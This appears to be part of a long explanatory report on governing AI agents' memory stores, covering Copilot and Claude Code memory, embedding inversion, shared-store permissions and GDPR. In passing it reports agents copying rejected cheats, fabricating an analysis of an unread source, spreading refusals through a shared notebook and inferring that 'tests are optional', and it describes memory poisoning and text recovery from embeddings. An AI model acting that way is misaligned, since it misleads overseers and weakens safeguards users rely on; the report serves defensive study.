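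Reading more of the conversation helped models keep valid memories, but they still accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones. Many of the errors that Liu and Zhao looked for combined true details into a false memory. One conversation mentioned a woman's hope of setting up a sports academy and, separately, her supportive friends. According to the memory, she was already building the academy with their support. Asking for more detailed checks could make models reject valid memories. When models had to confirm four extra details, all of them true, one model's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, although another's hardly changed.

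GovMem can check a wider range of claims than Copilot Memory. For example, it can assess a claim about how a customer approves invoices, provided that the agents' records contain evidence. Copilot's check works only for claims that cite code. This limit is part of the reason the check is reliable and takes little work, because the code is outside the memory store and is usually enough to determine whether the claim is true.

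### When the claim is a goal

The code can't fully confirm the memory in GitHub's own example. The three cited lines show that the version numbers match, but not that they must match, which the agent inferred from the change it was reviewing. If a developer later updates only the server's version number, an agent checking the memory will find that the code contradicts it. The right response may be to fix the code, as GitHub intends, but the prompt also encourages agents to correct memories that the code contradicts. The agent could therefore mistake a violated rule for an outdated one and remove it.

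This difficulty applies to every goal and value. If a factual memory conflicts with the code, the memory is wrong, but if a goal conflicts with the code, the code may be what needs to change. No line of code could prove or refute "This project should put speed first." An agent could cite fifty recent changes that favored speed, but if the same memory influenced the agents that wrote those changes, the citations would be worthless as evidence, even though they were real and current.

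GovMem's test of independent support helps somewhat here. It would trace the fifty changes back to one note and no longer count them as fifty separate pieces of support. Applied to Anthropic's shared notebook, it might have detected that the later refusals all followed an entry the agents had read, and referred the matter to a person. But independent support can't determine what a project's goal should be. If ten agents with nothing in common all concluded that speed should come first, their agreement might be good evidence that speed would benefit the project, but it wouldn't give them the authority to adopt that goal.

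Copilot's check is much weaker for personal preferences, where there is no code to check against. Since May 2026, Copilot has also stored preferences that users state or imply, such as how they like changes structured, and these follow the user from one project to another (GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026)). The citations can include the user's own words, but GitHub says Copilot then uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. Even an exact quotation, such as "go ahead, no need to check with me," doesn't show how long the user meant it to apply.

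The 28-day limit may not remove a bad preference either. It works well for facts that no longer come up, but a preference for speed could be relevant to almost every task. If the agent judges each time that the preference still applies, each use could restart the 28 days. It would be safer to give a goal an end date when somebody sets the goal, such as the day of the release, and to let only a person extend that date.

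Part of a goal can still be restated as a factual claim. For example, an agent can replace "This project should put speed first," which can't be checked, with "the project lead decided on June 3 to put speed first until the release," and cite the message. Another agent can open the message, and anyone in doubt can ask the project lead. This check establishes who made the decision and how far it extends, while whether it was wise is left to the people responsible for it.

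VS Code recommends keeping the facts and rules a team depends on under version control, as Augment Code does for team rules, and leaving agents' memory for knowledge that nobody has reviewed yet. A team could also keep its priorities in a version-controlled document, which would give Copilot a line to cite. This protects the goal only if a person reads changes to the document, because an agent that could edit the file and merge its own edit could write both the goal and the evidence for it.

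Many goals will never be documented, because an agent inferred them from how people behaved. When there is no decision to cite, the agent can store the observation that led to the inference, such as "the user asked for a quick fix on the day of a release," and leave the goal out. If the goal would change what the agent does next, it can ask the person in charge. This should require far fewer questions than reviewing every memory, and each would concern a decision that person is entitled to make.

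## Claude Code's memory files: plain text compared with embeddings

Claude Code's memory files are plain text, so the user can open them in any editor. Mallen proposed keeping memory stores legible because people have to be able to read a memory to check the evidence for it or ask who set a goal.

### Two kinds of file

People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions such as how to run a project's tests, and Claude writes auto memory, which holds notes for its own later use. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a file's location determines whose sessions it affects.

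| File | Where it is | Whose sessions it affects | What loads at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organization's CLAUDE.md | A system folder | Everyone on that machine | The whole file |
| A personal CLAUDE.md | The .claude folder in the user's home folder | One user, in all projects | The whole file |
| A project's CLAUDE.md | The project's own folder | Everyone on the project, through version control | The whole file |
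| CLAUDE.local.md | The project's folder, outside version control | One user, in one project | The whole file |
| MEMORY.md, the index of auto memory | A folder for each project, inside the user's .claude folder | One user, in one project, on one machine | The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first |
| Auto memory's topic files | The same folder as MEMORY.md | The same as MEMORY.md | Nothing, until Claude opens one |

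Claude Code combines the CLAUDE.md files, from the broadest scope to the narrowest, and none overrides another. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either. These files are guidance that Claude may not follow, so a rule that must hold whatever Claude decides belongs in a hook. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before each commit.

Auto memory is on by default when Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. Claude notes the user's role and preferences, corrections, approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information. It skips anything it could work out from the code, which keeps the notes short but leaves little that a check like GitHub Copilot's could verify.

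Claude Code displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when Claude writes to memory. The user can run /memory to list the files, open them for editing or switch auto memory off. A project's settings can also switch it off for that project alone. Notes stay until the user or Claude removes them, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period. A user might therefore find a note such as "tests are optional here" long after the transcript that would explain it has been deleted.

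Colleagues can see every change to a project's CLAUDE.md in version control. Auto memory is normally stored outside the project. Claude Code records when notes were last changed, but the documentation describes no history of earlier wordings. When the index nears its size limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to merge entries or drop stale ones. In the process, "skip the slow tests" could become "tests are optional here", with no earlier version to compare. A user who wants a history can move the notes to a folder under version control.

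Users can also ask Claude to audit their instruction files for outdated or conflicting content. Claude proposes edits and changes nothing until the user agrees. By default, the audit covers CLAUDE.md files, skills and several other kinds of instruction, but not auto memory.

OpenClaw uses similar files. According to its *Memory overview*, USER.md holds preferences, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold each day's notes. The agent normally reads USER.md and MEMORY.md at the start of a session and searches the older daily notes when it needs them. A process called dreaming, now on by default, moves selected notes into MEMORY.md. According to *Memory architecture*, dreaming also writes a summary of the changes for people to read and saves the previous version of the file so a reviewer can compare the two.

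### From text files to vectors

Other formats are less legible but make search faster or prompts shorter. The table lists the formats from most to least legible.

| Format | Seeing a change | Comparing versions | Deleting an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text files | Read the file or the changed lines | Compare line by line | Delete the lines and any copies |
| Structured records, with fields such as source and date | Look for new or altered fields | Compare field by field, if the system keeps old records | Delete the record and any summaries based on it |
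| Knowledge graph, which links people and things by labeled relationships | Look up the new link and what it connects | Compare the graph at two dates, if it records dates | Remove the link and anything a model inferred from it |
| Text found through embeddings | Read the text and try some searches | Compare the text, then repeat the searches | Delete the text and its embedding |
| Vectors or a model's internal states alone | Compare how agents behave with and without the memory | Repeat the same tasks with each version | Delete the vectors, or rebuild the memory if it blends many sources |

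*GitOfThoughts* (2026) describes a system that keeps agents' reasoning and memory as text in git, the version-control program most software teams use. A reviewer can see which lines changed between a successful run and a failed one. When two agents merge their memories, git flags the conflicts for a person to resolve.

Knowledge graphs suit facts that change over time. In the knowledge graph system Graphiti, a link between, for example, Alice and the role of administrator can carry dates, so a reviewer can see when it stopped being true. However, Dosu cites a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti could overwrite details stored about a person or thing, rather than on a link, which would erase part of the history. Dosu also points out that deleting a conversation doesn't remove its contents from profiles, summaries or graph links that a model made from it.

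### Readable notes in unpredictable combinations

An embedding index usually sits beside readable text and doesn't replace it. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its notes in text files and builds a separate index for searching them. A common way to compare a request with a note is to measure the angle between their embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value near 1 usually means that the two texts have similar meanings. A reviewer can still read every note, but it is hard to foresee which ones will surface together, because that depends on the wording of future requests. OpenClaw's search also takes account of age and importance:

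score = relevance × 0.5^(d/30) × w

Here d is the note's age in days and w is a weight for its importance. Suppose the daily notes contain a user's instruction from 60 days ago to run every test, and a new note from the agent saying tests are optional. If they are equally relevant and important, the instruction scores a quarter as much as the agent's note. Both are readable, but the agent may retrieve only its own note.

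The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 200 notes, about 1.3 million sets of three could come up together. Some notes do harm only in combination. Dosu describes MemPoison, a set of 1,227 test cases in which defenses that act only when a note is written did poorly against entries that looked harmless until later notes or events triggered them. A reviewer can sample the combinations by trying typical requests and reading the notes that come up together. OpenClaw also reduces the number of combinations by adding notes to a conversation unprompted only from its two long-term files.

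### Whether opaque memory is worth its cost

With latent memory, the model reads vectors or internal states instead of words. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, suggests that this can reduce delays and preserve finer detail. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) agrees that latent memory saves time and tokens (the word fragments a model processes), but warns that it is harder for people to inspect and edit than text.

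The best evidence for latent memory comes from question answering. *Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour et al., 2026) turns each document into an embedding, then combines all the embeddings into 16 vectors suited to the current question. The language model reads those vectors instead of the documents. Memorilla had the best average score across eight tests, 49.7, compared with 38.0 for mem0. When checking claims against a knowledge base, the model was right 84.3% of the time with Memorilla and 80.4% of the time when it read all the documents in full, which took 108 times as many tokens.

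Memorilla did worse where exact wording mattered. On story questions beginning with "who" or "which," retrieving text passages worked better. On medical questions with only four short abstracts, Memorilla scored 59%, while five competing methods scored 67% or 69%. A format that keeps the gist but loses details is a poor way to store a permission, because the details include who gave it and how long it lasts.

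*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to decide how many vectors to use for each retrieved memory. Compared with the strongest competitor, it improved question-answering accuracy by about a quarter with two small models. Success on simulated household tasks rose by 66% with the smaller model and 27% with the larger one.

These gains may not come from the format alone. Memorilla was trained on practice examples from all eight tests, while mem0 and plain text retrieval used models without further training. ElasticMem also trained the model that reads the memory. Fallahpour and colleagues say that the savings appear mainly with large collections, and that the method may not carry over to coding. Claude Code loads at most 25 kilobytes of its index, or about 4,000 words, at the start of a session, so replacing it with vectors would save little. *GitOfThoughts* reports that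 memory didn't improve accuracy on new problems in any format tested, which weakens the case for giving up legibility to get better answers.

Developers can keep both text and vectors. ElasticMem stores the original text of each memory beside its internal states, and *NextMem* (2026) trains its vectors so that a model can turn them back into the original text. A reviewer could correct the text and rebuild the vectors from it. But the agent would still act on the vectors, so someone would have to test its behavior to learn what they convey.

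### Recovering text from an embedding

The numbers in an embedding can sometimes be turned back into the original text. Some companies have assumed this was impossible and stored embeddings instead of text to protect privacy. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues used a method called vec2text to show that this was unsafe. A model guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the target embedding and revises the guess to bring the two closer. At its best, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words.

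That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it came from an older embedding model and short passages. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and recovered 94%, but only 8% with passages of about 81 tokens and one of OpenAI's older embedding models. The paper also reports recovering 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones. Storing the embeddings at lower precision offered some protection. On one set of documents, it cut a score for how closely the recovered wording matched the original from 59 to 19 without making search worse.

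In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested newer embedding models on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a one-sentence memory. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring capitalization. These rates are lower than in the older test, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because this attack revised each guess at most five times, compared with 50 in the older test's strongest setting. They also didn't measure how much a model could guess without the embedding, so familiar phrasing may explain some of the matches.

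Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took more than 60 hours on five graphics processors and required many pairs of texts and embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method that needs no training and no leaked pairs, only the ability to query the embedding model.

Text recovered from embeddings is therefore accurate enough to threaten privacy, since an attacker can gain from knowing roughly what a note was about. It is not accurate enough for a reviewer, who needs the exact words because one wrong word can turn "run the slow tests" into "skip the slow tests".

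A deleted embedding may also remain on disk. For *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, an embedding database. The database no longer returned those records, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from its files. In a test with 98 biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the names from deleted embeddings. This is mainly a privacy problem, because an agent can't retrieve a memory that the database no longer returns.

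Chakraborttii and colleagues handle deletion by encrypting the embeddings and discarding the key, which works only if no copy of the key survives. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a command that removes the notes OpenClaw has traced to a chosen session, but the project warns that its record of forgotten sessions doesn't prove the underlying data is gone.

### Whether plain text is safe

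Readable text doesn't help if nobody reads it, and nobody read Anthropic's shared notebook for three days. A full Claude Code index takes about 17 minutes to read at a normal pace. If the imaginary company's 1,000 agents all had full indexes, reading every index once would take about 280 hours. The topic files would take longer, since the index's 25-kilobyte limit doesn't apply to them.

A person can also read every word of a note and miss its effect on a model. The MEMDRIFT anecdotes about short showers made agents choose weaker checks, though few reviewers would have objected to them. In research on subliminal learning, a model with a particular trait produced text with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that text acquired the trait. This happened mainly when both models had the same starting point. Reading a note doesn't train a model,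 so the research is weak evidence about ordinary memory files. It is more relevant if a developer retrains models on what agents have written, which is one of the kinds of memory that worry Mallen.

People and models may not see the same text. Before Claude reads a CLAUDE.md file at the start of a session, Claude Code removes comments that are separate from the other text. A reviewer might approve "skip the slow tests" because a comment below it limits the rule to the June release, but Claude would see only the rule. OpenClaw uses comments to store the phrases that trigger a note, and programs that display formatted text often hide comments from the reader. A reviewer should therefore read the raw file and check that each limit is part of the rule itself.

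Text also spreads easily because any language model can read it. OpenClaw can import Claude Code's auto memory after the user reviews the list of files and confirms. It puts the imported notes in a separate folder, but its agent can search that folder, so a note such as "tests are optional here" could still reach an agent that took no part in the original work. Within Claude Code, sessions working on separate copies of one project on the same machine can share a single auto memory folder. Opaque memory has the advantage of spreading less easily because, as Fallahpour and colleagues point out, stored internal states work only with the model that produced them.

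The main reply in favor of text is that programs can search it when people don't have time to read it. Searching every store for "tests are optional" takes seconds and shows how far that exact sentence has spread. A filter can also flag phrases such as "no need to ask" for a person to check. These methods miss paraphrases, and OpenClaw relies on records of where memories came from, on the grounds that scanning is unreliable against planted facts.

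Memory is much harder to search when it isn't stored as text. A database of embeddings can return the entries closest to a phrase, but the reviewer can't read them. If memory were stored as internal states, the reviewer would have to give agents tasks and infer the memory's contents from what they did, and might never discover a goal that matters only in rare situations.

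## Memory stores in Claude Managed Agents: who may write to shared memory

Claude Managed Agents, the service that offers dreaming, also keeps memory as text files, but many agents can share the same files. A bad note in a shared store reaches everyone whose agents read it, whereas one in a programmer's Claude Code folder mostly affects that programmer. The developer therefore has to decide which agents may write to the shared store.

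### What each control prevents

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session when it starts. Each store appears to the agent as a folder, which the developer makes either read-write or read-only. Read-write is the default, so every agent can change a store unless the developer restricts access. The file system rejects any write to a read-only folder, which is far more dependable than instructing agents not to edit certain notes.

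Anthropic's launch post, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, suggests combining a read-only store for the whole organization with a writable store for each user. An agent working for one user can't open other users' notes, because the developer hasn't attached those users' stores to the session. But the agent can write in its user's store that a company rule "doesn't apply to small fixes." In the next session it will find both the rule and the exception, and Anthropic's documentation sets no order of priority between stores.

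Every change to a memory creates a version, which nobody can alter except by redacting it. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the version records the time, the kind of change, and whether a session, a person or another program made it. When an agent makes the change, the version identifies the session but not the person who started it. A company that wants to know whose work led to the note "tests are optional here" therefore needs its own record of which user each session served. The version doesn't include the agent's evidence either, but the session's log lists the files the agent opened before it wrote the note.

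To undo a change, the developer fetches an earlier version and writes its text back. Versions last at least 30 days, even if someone deletes the memory, and recent versions of an existing memory last longer. Restoring the old text repairs the file, but not the work agents did after reading the changed version or the notes they then wrote in other stores. The session logs can help the developer find that work and those notes, since they also record what agents read.

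Redaction blanks out the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when. It is meant for leaked passwords and personal data that a company has to erase. It is a poor way to handle a note that is merely wrong, because investigators lose the wording that misled the agents.

The remaining control stops two writers from overwriting each other's edits. Suppose two programs fetch a release checklist at the same time. One adds a security scan and saves. The other adds a backup and saves its own copy, which lacks the scan, so the first edit is lost. To prevent this, a program can send its edit with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text it read. If the stored text has changed since then, the hashes don't match and the service refuses the edit. The program then reads the new text and tries again, and the checklist ends up with both steps. The check doesn't evaluate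 an edit's content, so the retry would also have saved a harmful edit such as "tests are optional here."

### Three memories and one shared store

Suppose Ana and Ben are programmers and Ruth is responsible for releases. They use a coding agent and a release agent, and both agents read an organization-wide store. Three memories could go into it. The first is that Ana prefers that summaries of code changes leave out the risks. The second is that "tests are optional here," which the coding agent concluded after several rushed fixes for Ana. The third is that the company requires a full test run before every release.

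| Memory | Every agent can write | Read-only, with Ruth as maintainer | Staging area, from which Ruth promotes entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's preference | Ben's summaries lose their risks too | Goes into Ana's own store | Ruth declines it, and it stays in Ana's own store |
| The agent's inference | Both agents can act on it immediately | Can't enter the shared store but may enter Ana's | Ruth sees it, checks the evidence and rejects it |
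| The company's rule | Any agent can weaken or delete it | Only Ruth can change it | Only Ruth can change it |

Ben's trouble under open writing is realistic. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that served several users from shared memory. In one example, a user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months, which the agent stores. A later user who asks the same question but means the calendar year gets a wrong answer, with no sign that anything has changed. Across three sets of tasks, harmless conventions like this one spoiled 57% to 71% of later users' test runs. The researchers chose conventions and tasks that were likely to clash, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

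Yang and colleagues also had a model remove personal conventions before anything entered the shared memory. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% for an agent working in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% for one that queried hospital records. The second agent also stored the code it had written, where a convention can survive after the model has removed it from the text. Keeping Ana's preference in her own store avoids the problem without any rewriting.

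A named maintainer is also useful because old entries may stay if nobody has the job of removing them. In *Agentsensus* (2026), agents in simulated stories shared a memory and could revise, link or forget entries whenever they chose. They saved and searched constantly but never used the other three actions, with either of the two models tested.

If the store is read-only, Ruth may never hear about something useful an agent has learned. A staging area solves this by giving agents a separate place for proposals. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for shared workspaces, in which colleagues' drafts don't affect the published version. Owners control everything, stewards can edit, and viewers can use the workspace but not change it.

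Managed Agents has no built-in staging area, but a developer can build one from a writable store for proposals and a program that copies approved entries into the read-only store. The service has no write-only setting, so an agent that can write proposals can also read them. Each user therefore needs a separate proposal store. In a shared one, "tests are optional here" could spread to other users' agents before Ruth saw it. An agent might also edit a proposal after Ruth has read it, so the program should copy the version she approved, or compare hashes before copying.

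Staging also makes review manageable. If the imaginary company's agents proposed 2% of their 12,000 daily memories for the shared store, one person working full time could review all 240 in an eight-hour day, at two minutes each.

### Rules about who may read a shared memory

Researchers have mostly studied who may read shared memories. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, use two sets of permissions that can change over time. One lists which agents each user may use, and the other lists which resources, such as databases, each agent may open. Every memory keeps a permanent record of the agents that contributed to it and the resources they used. When agent a works for user u at time t, it can read these memories:

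M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to memory m, and A(u, t) is the set the user may currently use. R(m) is the set of resources the memory is based on, and R(a, t) is the set the agent may currently open. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Suppose the release agent writes a memory after reading customer contracts. Ana's coding agent can read it only if Ana may use the release agent and the coding agent may open the contracts itself. If Ana later loses access, Ana's agents lose it too.

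In a test with five simulated users asking questions about news articles, sharing memories cut calls to outside sources by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and improved accuracy only slightly. Rezazadeh and colleagues warn that their system could still break its rules, because a language model rewrites memories before storing them. The rules also don't check whether a memory is true or wise, so one like "Tests are optional here" would reach everybody with the right permissions.

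In *AIM*, Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) have a model label each memory public or private. The search index enforces the label, so only the owner can retrieve a private memory. In tests with 93 simulated users, the best model chose the right label 96.0% of the time. The index also enforces the wrong labels, about 40 in every 1,000 memories. Only the user who created a memory can change or delete it, which stops one user's agent from overwriting another's notes but also prevents a colleague who spots a mistake from correcting it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that any user can add false information to public memory.

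Leaving the agent to apply access rules itself works less well. *GateMem* (2026) tested this with 2,218 questions about shared memories in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. The agents knew who was asking and what the rules were. These are the results for GPT-5.4 in the hospital tests:

| How the agent used its memory | Legitimate questions answered properly | Failures to protect restricted information | Failures to forget deleted information |
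|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Search without access rules | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Search that took account of access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| mem0 | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% |

Adding access rules to the search more than halved the failures to protect information, but the agent also answered far fewer legitimate questions. In the office tests, though, the same change cut those failures from 29.8% to 19.9% and raised usefulness by two points. No method did well on everything. Putting the whole history in the context window gave the best hospital results but failed to protect restricted information 33.9% of the time in the office tests.

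Many failures came from indirect questions. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was about dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. An agent using mem0 classed its answer as redacted, but the answer still named dermatology.

Enforcing access rules outside the model is safer, but only if the rules cover every way of reading a memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, with 24 agents in four groups. Searches limited to an agent's own group still returned forbidden memories in 72 of 164 attempts. An agent without permission to read outside its group could also open another group's memory using its identifier, because the service checked only that the agent and the memory belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed this second fault during the study, and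 the service then blocked all 36 repeat attempts.

Labels can create the same false confidence. Neo4j's graph database documentation, *Cross-agent memory sharing*, warns that storing a user's name with a memory doesn't automatically restrict who can read it, and recommends relying on separate workspaces or databases. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which separate stores, filtering by owner, and checking ownership after the search could each block leaks between users. With separate stores, as in Managed Agents, developers don't have to remember to filter every search.

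MemClaw also shows that an accurate history doesn't protect a correct entry from being replaced. Margalit and colleagues correctly reconstructed all 50 chains of linked memories they had planted, including the author of every entry. But in all 90 cases where the service accepted two contradictory entries, the newer one replaced the older. As with dreaming's preference for the latest value, an agent's inference could therefore replace Ruth's requirement, and the history would accurately record the change. The service's duplicate filter also rejected some contradicting entries because their wording was so similar, so it might reject a correction from "tests are optional" to "tests are required".

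### Whose approval should count

Ana can approve a note about her own summaries, but not one that would change Ben's. Someone responsible for everyone the memory affects should make that decision. For testing before a release, that person is Ruth. Responsibility is a better basis for approval than authorship because, under AIM's ownership rule, whoever first wrote down a company policy would control its wording, even if they had no say over the policy.

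Asking everyone affected is fairer in principle but rarely practical. If 1,000 people each spent 20 seconds on one proposed memory, they would spend more than five and a half hours in total. A company could instead let the responsible person decide, tell the people affected, and give them an easy way to object. Ruth may know less than Ana about why certain tests are slow, so a proposal should come with the evidence and the name of someone who can explain it.

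Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that every shared memory has some procedure for deciding what lasts, even if it is only a default setting. They warn that human approval can create bottlenecks and reflect the approver's biases, and they regard disagreement between approvers as an unsolved problem. Separate stores resolve some disagreements, such as when Ana's team and Ben's team want different summaries. If a memory would weaken a safeguard, it seems sensible to let any affected person suspend the memory until the responsible person has reviewed it again. This does little harm if the safeguard stays in force meanwhile, although a stubborn objector could delay a useful change.

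Cuadros and colleagues also recommend keeping rejected proposals so that people can see how a decision was reached. Vaid's agents often copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record, so these proposals belong in a store that reviewers can open but agents can't. The evidence for human approval is thin, coming from one system with 12 recorded events. Even after approval was in place, an agent in that system made up an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator recorded the failure and approved a rule requiring agents to abstain in such cases.

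### When one agent approves another's writes

A second agent could read the proposals before Ruth does, but it may share the first agent's mistake if both run on the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judging answers marked wrong ones as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves. They also tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same provider or family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer made little difference, so hiding the author's identity is a weak safeguard.

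A second review by the same model can still catch problems that the first missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a 52.2% overlap in the problems identified by reviewers running on the same model, but that figure doesn't measure how many problems both missed. Using another company's model should help, but the paper cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

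These results cover answers and errors but not goals, which a reviewer with the same training may share with the agent proposing the note. It therefore seems safer to let a same-model agent only reject proposals or flag them for a person, not approve them for the shared store. A wrong approval affects everyone, while a wrong rejection does limited harm because the note can stay in the user's own store. The reviewing agent also shouldn't have write access to the shared store, because the proposals it reads may contain planted instructions. It should only return a verdict for an ordinary program to carry out.

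### What separate stores cost

Restrictions on shared memory can block useful notes along with bad ones. Du notes that systems with several agents usually either share all their memory, which exposes private information, or isolate each agent, which prevents the agents from learning from one another. Du suggests giving agents access according to their roles, so that a project manager's agent could see summaries of a developer's work but not the code changes.

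Suppose 100 users' agents each run into the same faulty file converter once over 20 working days, or five a day. All 100 fail if they have separate stores, but if any agent can write to a shared store, the first agent's warning could spare the other 99. If Ruth has to approve the warning and takes two days, about ten agents fail before it reaches the rest. A false warning would spread the same way, so the delay also gives Ruth time to stop a mistake before it reaches everybody.

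Remembering mistakes can help agents a lot. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reports in Anthropic's launch post that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, costs by 27% and delays by 34%. Those figures don't separate what agents learned from each other from what each would have learned alone, so they can't show how much Rakuten would lose by dividing its stores.

The delay can vary by memory. Cuadros and colleagues suggest automatic selection where success is measurable and human approval where assessing it takes judgment. A program can try the file converter on a sample file and publish the warning within minutes, but a proposal to change how much testing a release needs should wait for Ruth.

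## European data protection law: reviewing memory while protecting the people in it

Ruth has to read a proposed memory to judge it, and she may also need its earlier versions and the sessions it came from. Those records are often about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts reading such records, keeping them, and reusing them for other purposes. A company that reads every memory and keeps every version to catch bad conclusions could therefore break the law.

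The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an agent's guess that "the user seems to prefer speed" is personal data, even if it is wrong. A note that "tests are optional here" usually isn't personal data, but it can become personal data if a provenance record shows that it came from Ana's work on a certain afternoon.

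### The duties that affect reviewers

| Duty | What a company must do | Effect on memory review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | Collect data for stated purposes and avoid incompatible new uses | Managers can't freely use an agent's notes to appraise staff |
| Data minimization, Article 5(1)(c) | Use only the data that the purpose requires | A reviewer should open the relevant entries, not the whole store |
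| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date | Outdated or unsupported notes about people have to go |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Keep data that identifies people no longer than necessary | Version histories and transcripts need an end date |
| Access, Article 15 | Give people a copy of their data and any available information about its source | The company must be able to find every note about a person |
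| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete data on request in certain cases | The company must also find the copies |
| Data protection by design and by default, Article 25 | Build these protections into the system | Separate stores and deletion tools should exist from the start |

Several of these duties also help against entrenchment. Purpose limitation has much the same effect as limiting a memory's scope, since either would keep a remark about short showers in a private chat out of a catalog merge. It is hard to apply to agents, though. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. Article 5(2) also requires a company to be able to show that it follows the rules, which means keeping records. Data protection and memory review therefore conflict mostly over people reading memories and companies keeping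 long histories.

A company also needs a legal basis for having someone read an agent's memories. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets out three conditions in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026): the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, accepts this basis for necessary and proportionate cybersecurity work on agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Searching memories for harmful goals could probably qualify too. But if a program can do the first pass, it is hard to argue that staff need to read everything. Data about health, religion and some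 other subjects also requires a separate justification under Article 9, which does not list legitimate interests.

### Who answers for facts about other people

Suppose Karim, a freelance tester, emails Ana that he is having medical treatment and will be slow to reply until October. Ana's agent reads the email and stores the fact. Karim never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know there is one. Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised this problem on December 4 in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), warning that people who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know that the agent may process their data.

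Responsibility falls mainly on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data. The agent can't be a controller, even if it chose to save the note on its own. Ana was working, so her employer is the controller. The AEPD treats a supplier that runs the agent for the employer as a processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf. A supplier that uses the same data for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes responsible for that use. Several companies had planned to train on private messages that their agents could read, but the Data Protection Commission has obtained commitments that they won't.

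The answer is less clear if Ana uses an agent at home to arrange dinner with Karim. Article 2(2)(c) exempts purely personal or household activities, so Ana probably has no GDPR duties. Under Recital 18, the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for those activities. The agent's supplier may therefore owe duties to Karim, even though it has no relationship with him and his name appears only in another person's notes. The AEPD's guidance doesn't cover household use, and the ICO lists the division of responsibility between companies as a new risk of agents.

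### One erasure request

Karim finishes his treatment and asks Ana's employer to erase what it holds about his illness. By now an agent has summarized the original memory, summarized that summary, and then summarized the result. The system has also computed an embedding of the original and copied the text of the original and all three summaries into a permanent audit log.

| Item | Content | How the company can find it | What it should do |
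|---|---|---|---|
| Original memory | "Karim is having medical treatment and will be slow to reply until October" | Search for his name | Delete it |
| First summary | "Karim is ill, so expect delays" | Search for his name | Delete it |
| Second summary | "Karim is slow to reply" | Search for his name | Delete it, since it comes from the health data and has lost both the reason and the end date |
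| Third summary | "Don't give urgent testing to freelancers" | Follow the record of its sources | Check whether it still identifies Karim and whether anything else supports it |
| Embedding | A list of numbers | Follow its link to the original | Delete it from the index and from the disk |
| Audit log | The text of all four entries | Follow the entries' identifiers | Remove the text or make it permanently unreadable |

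If the employer had no Article 9 justification for keeping the health data, Article 17 requires the employer to erase it. The employer normally has a month to tell Karim what it has done, but Article 12(3) allows two more months for complex requests.

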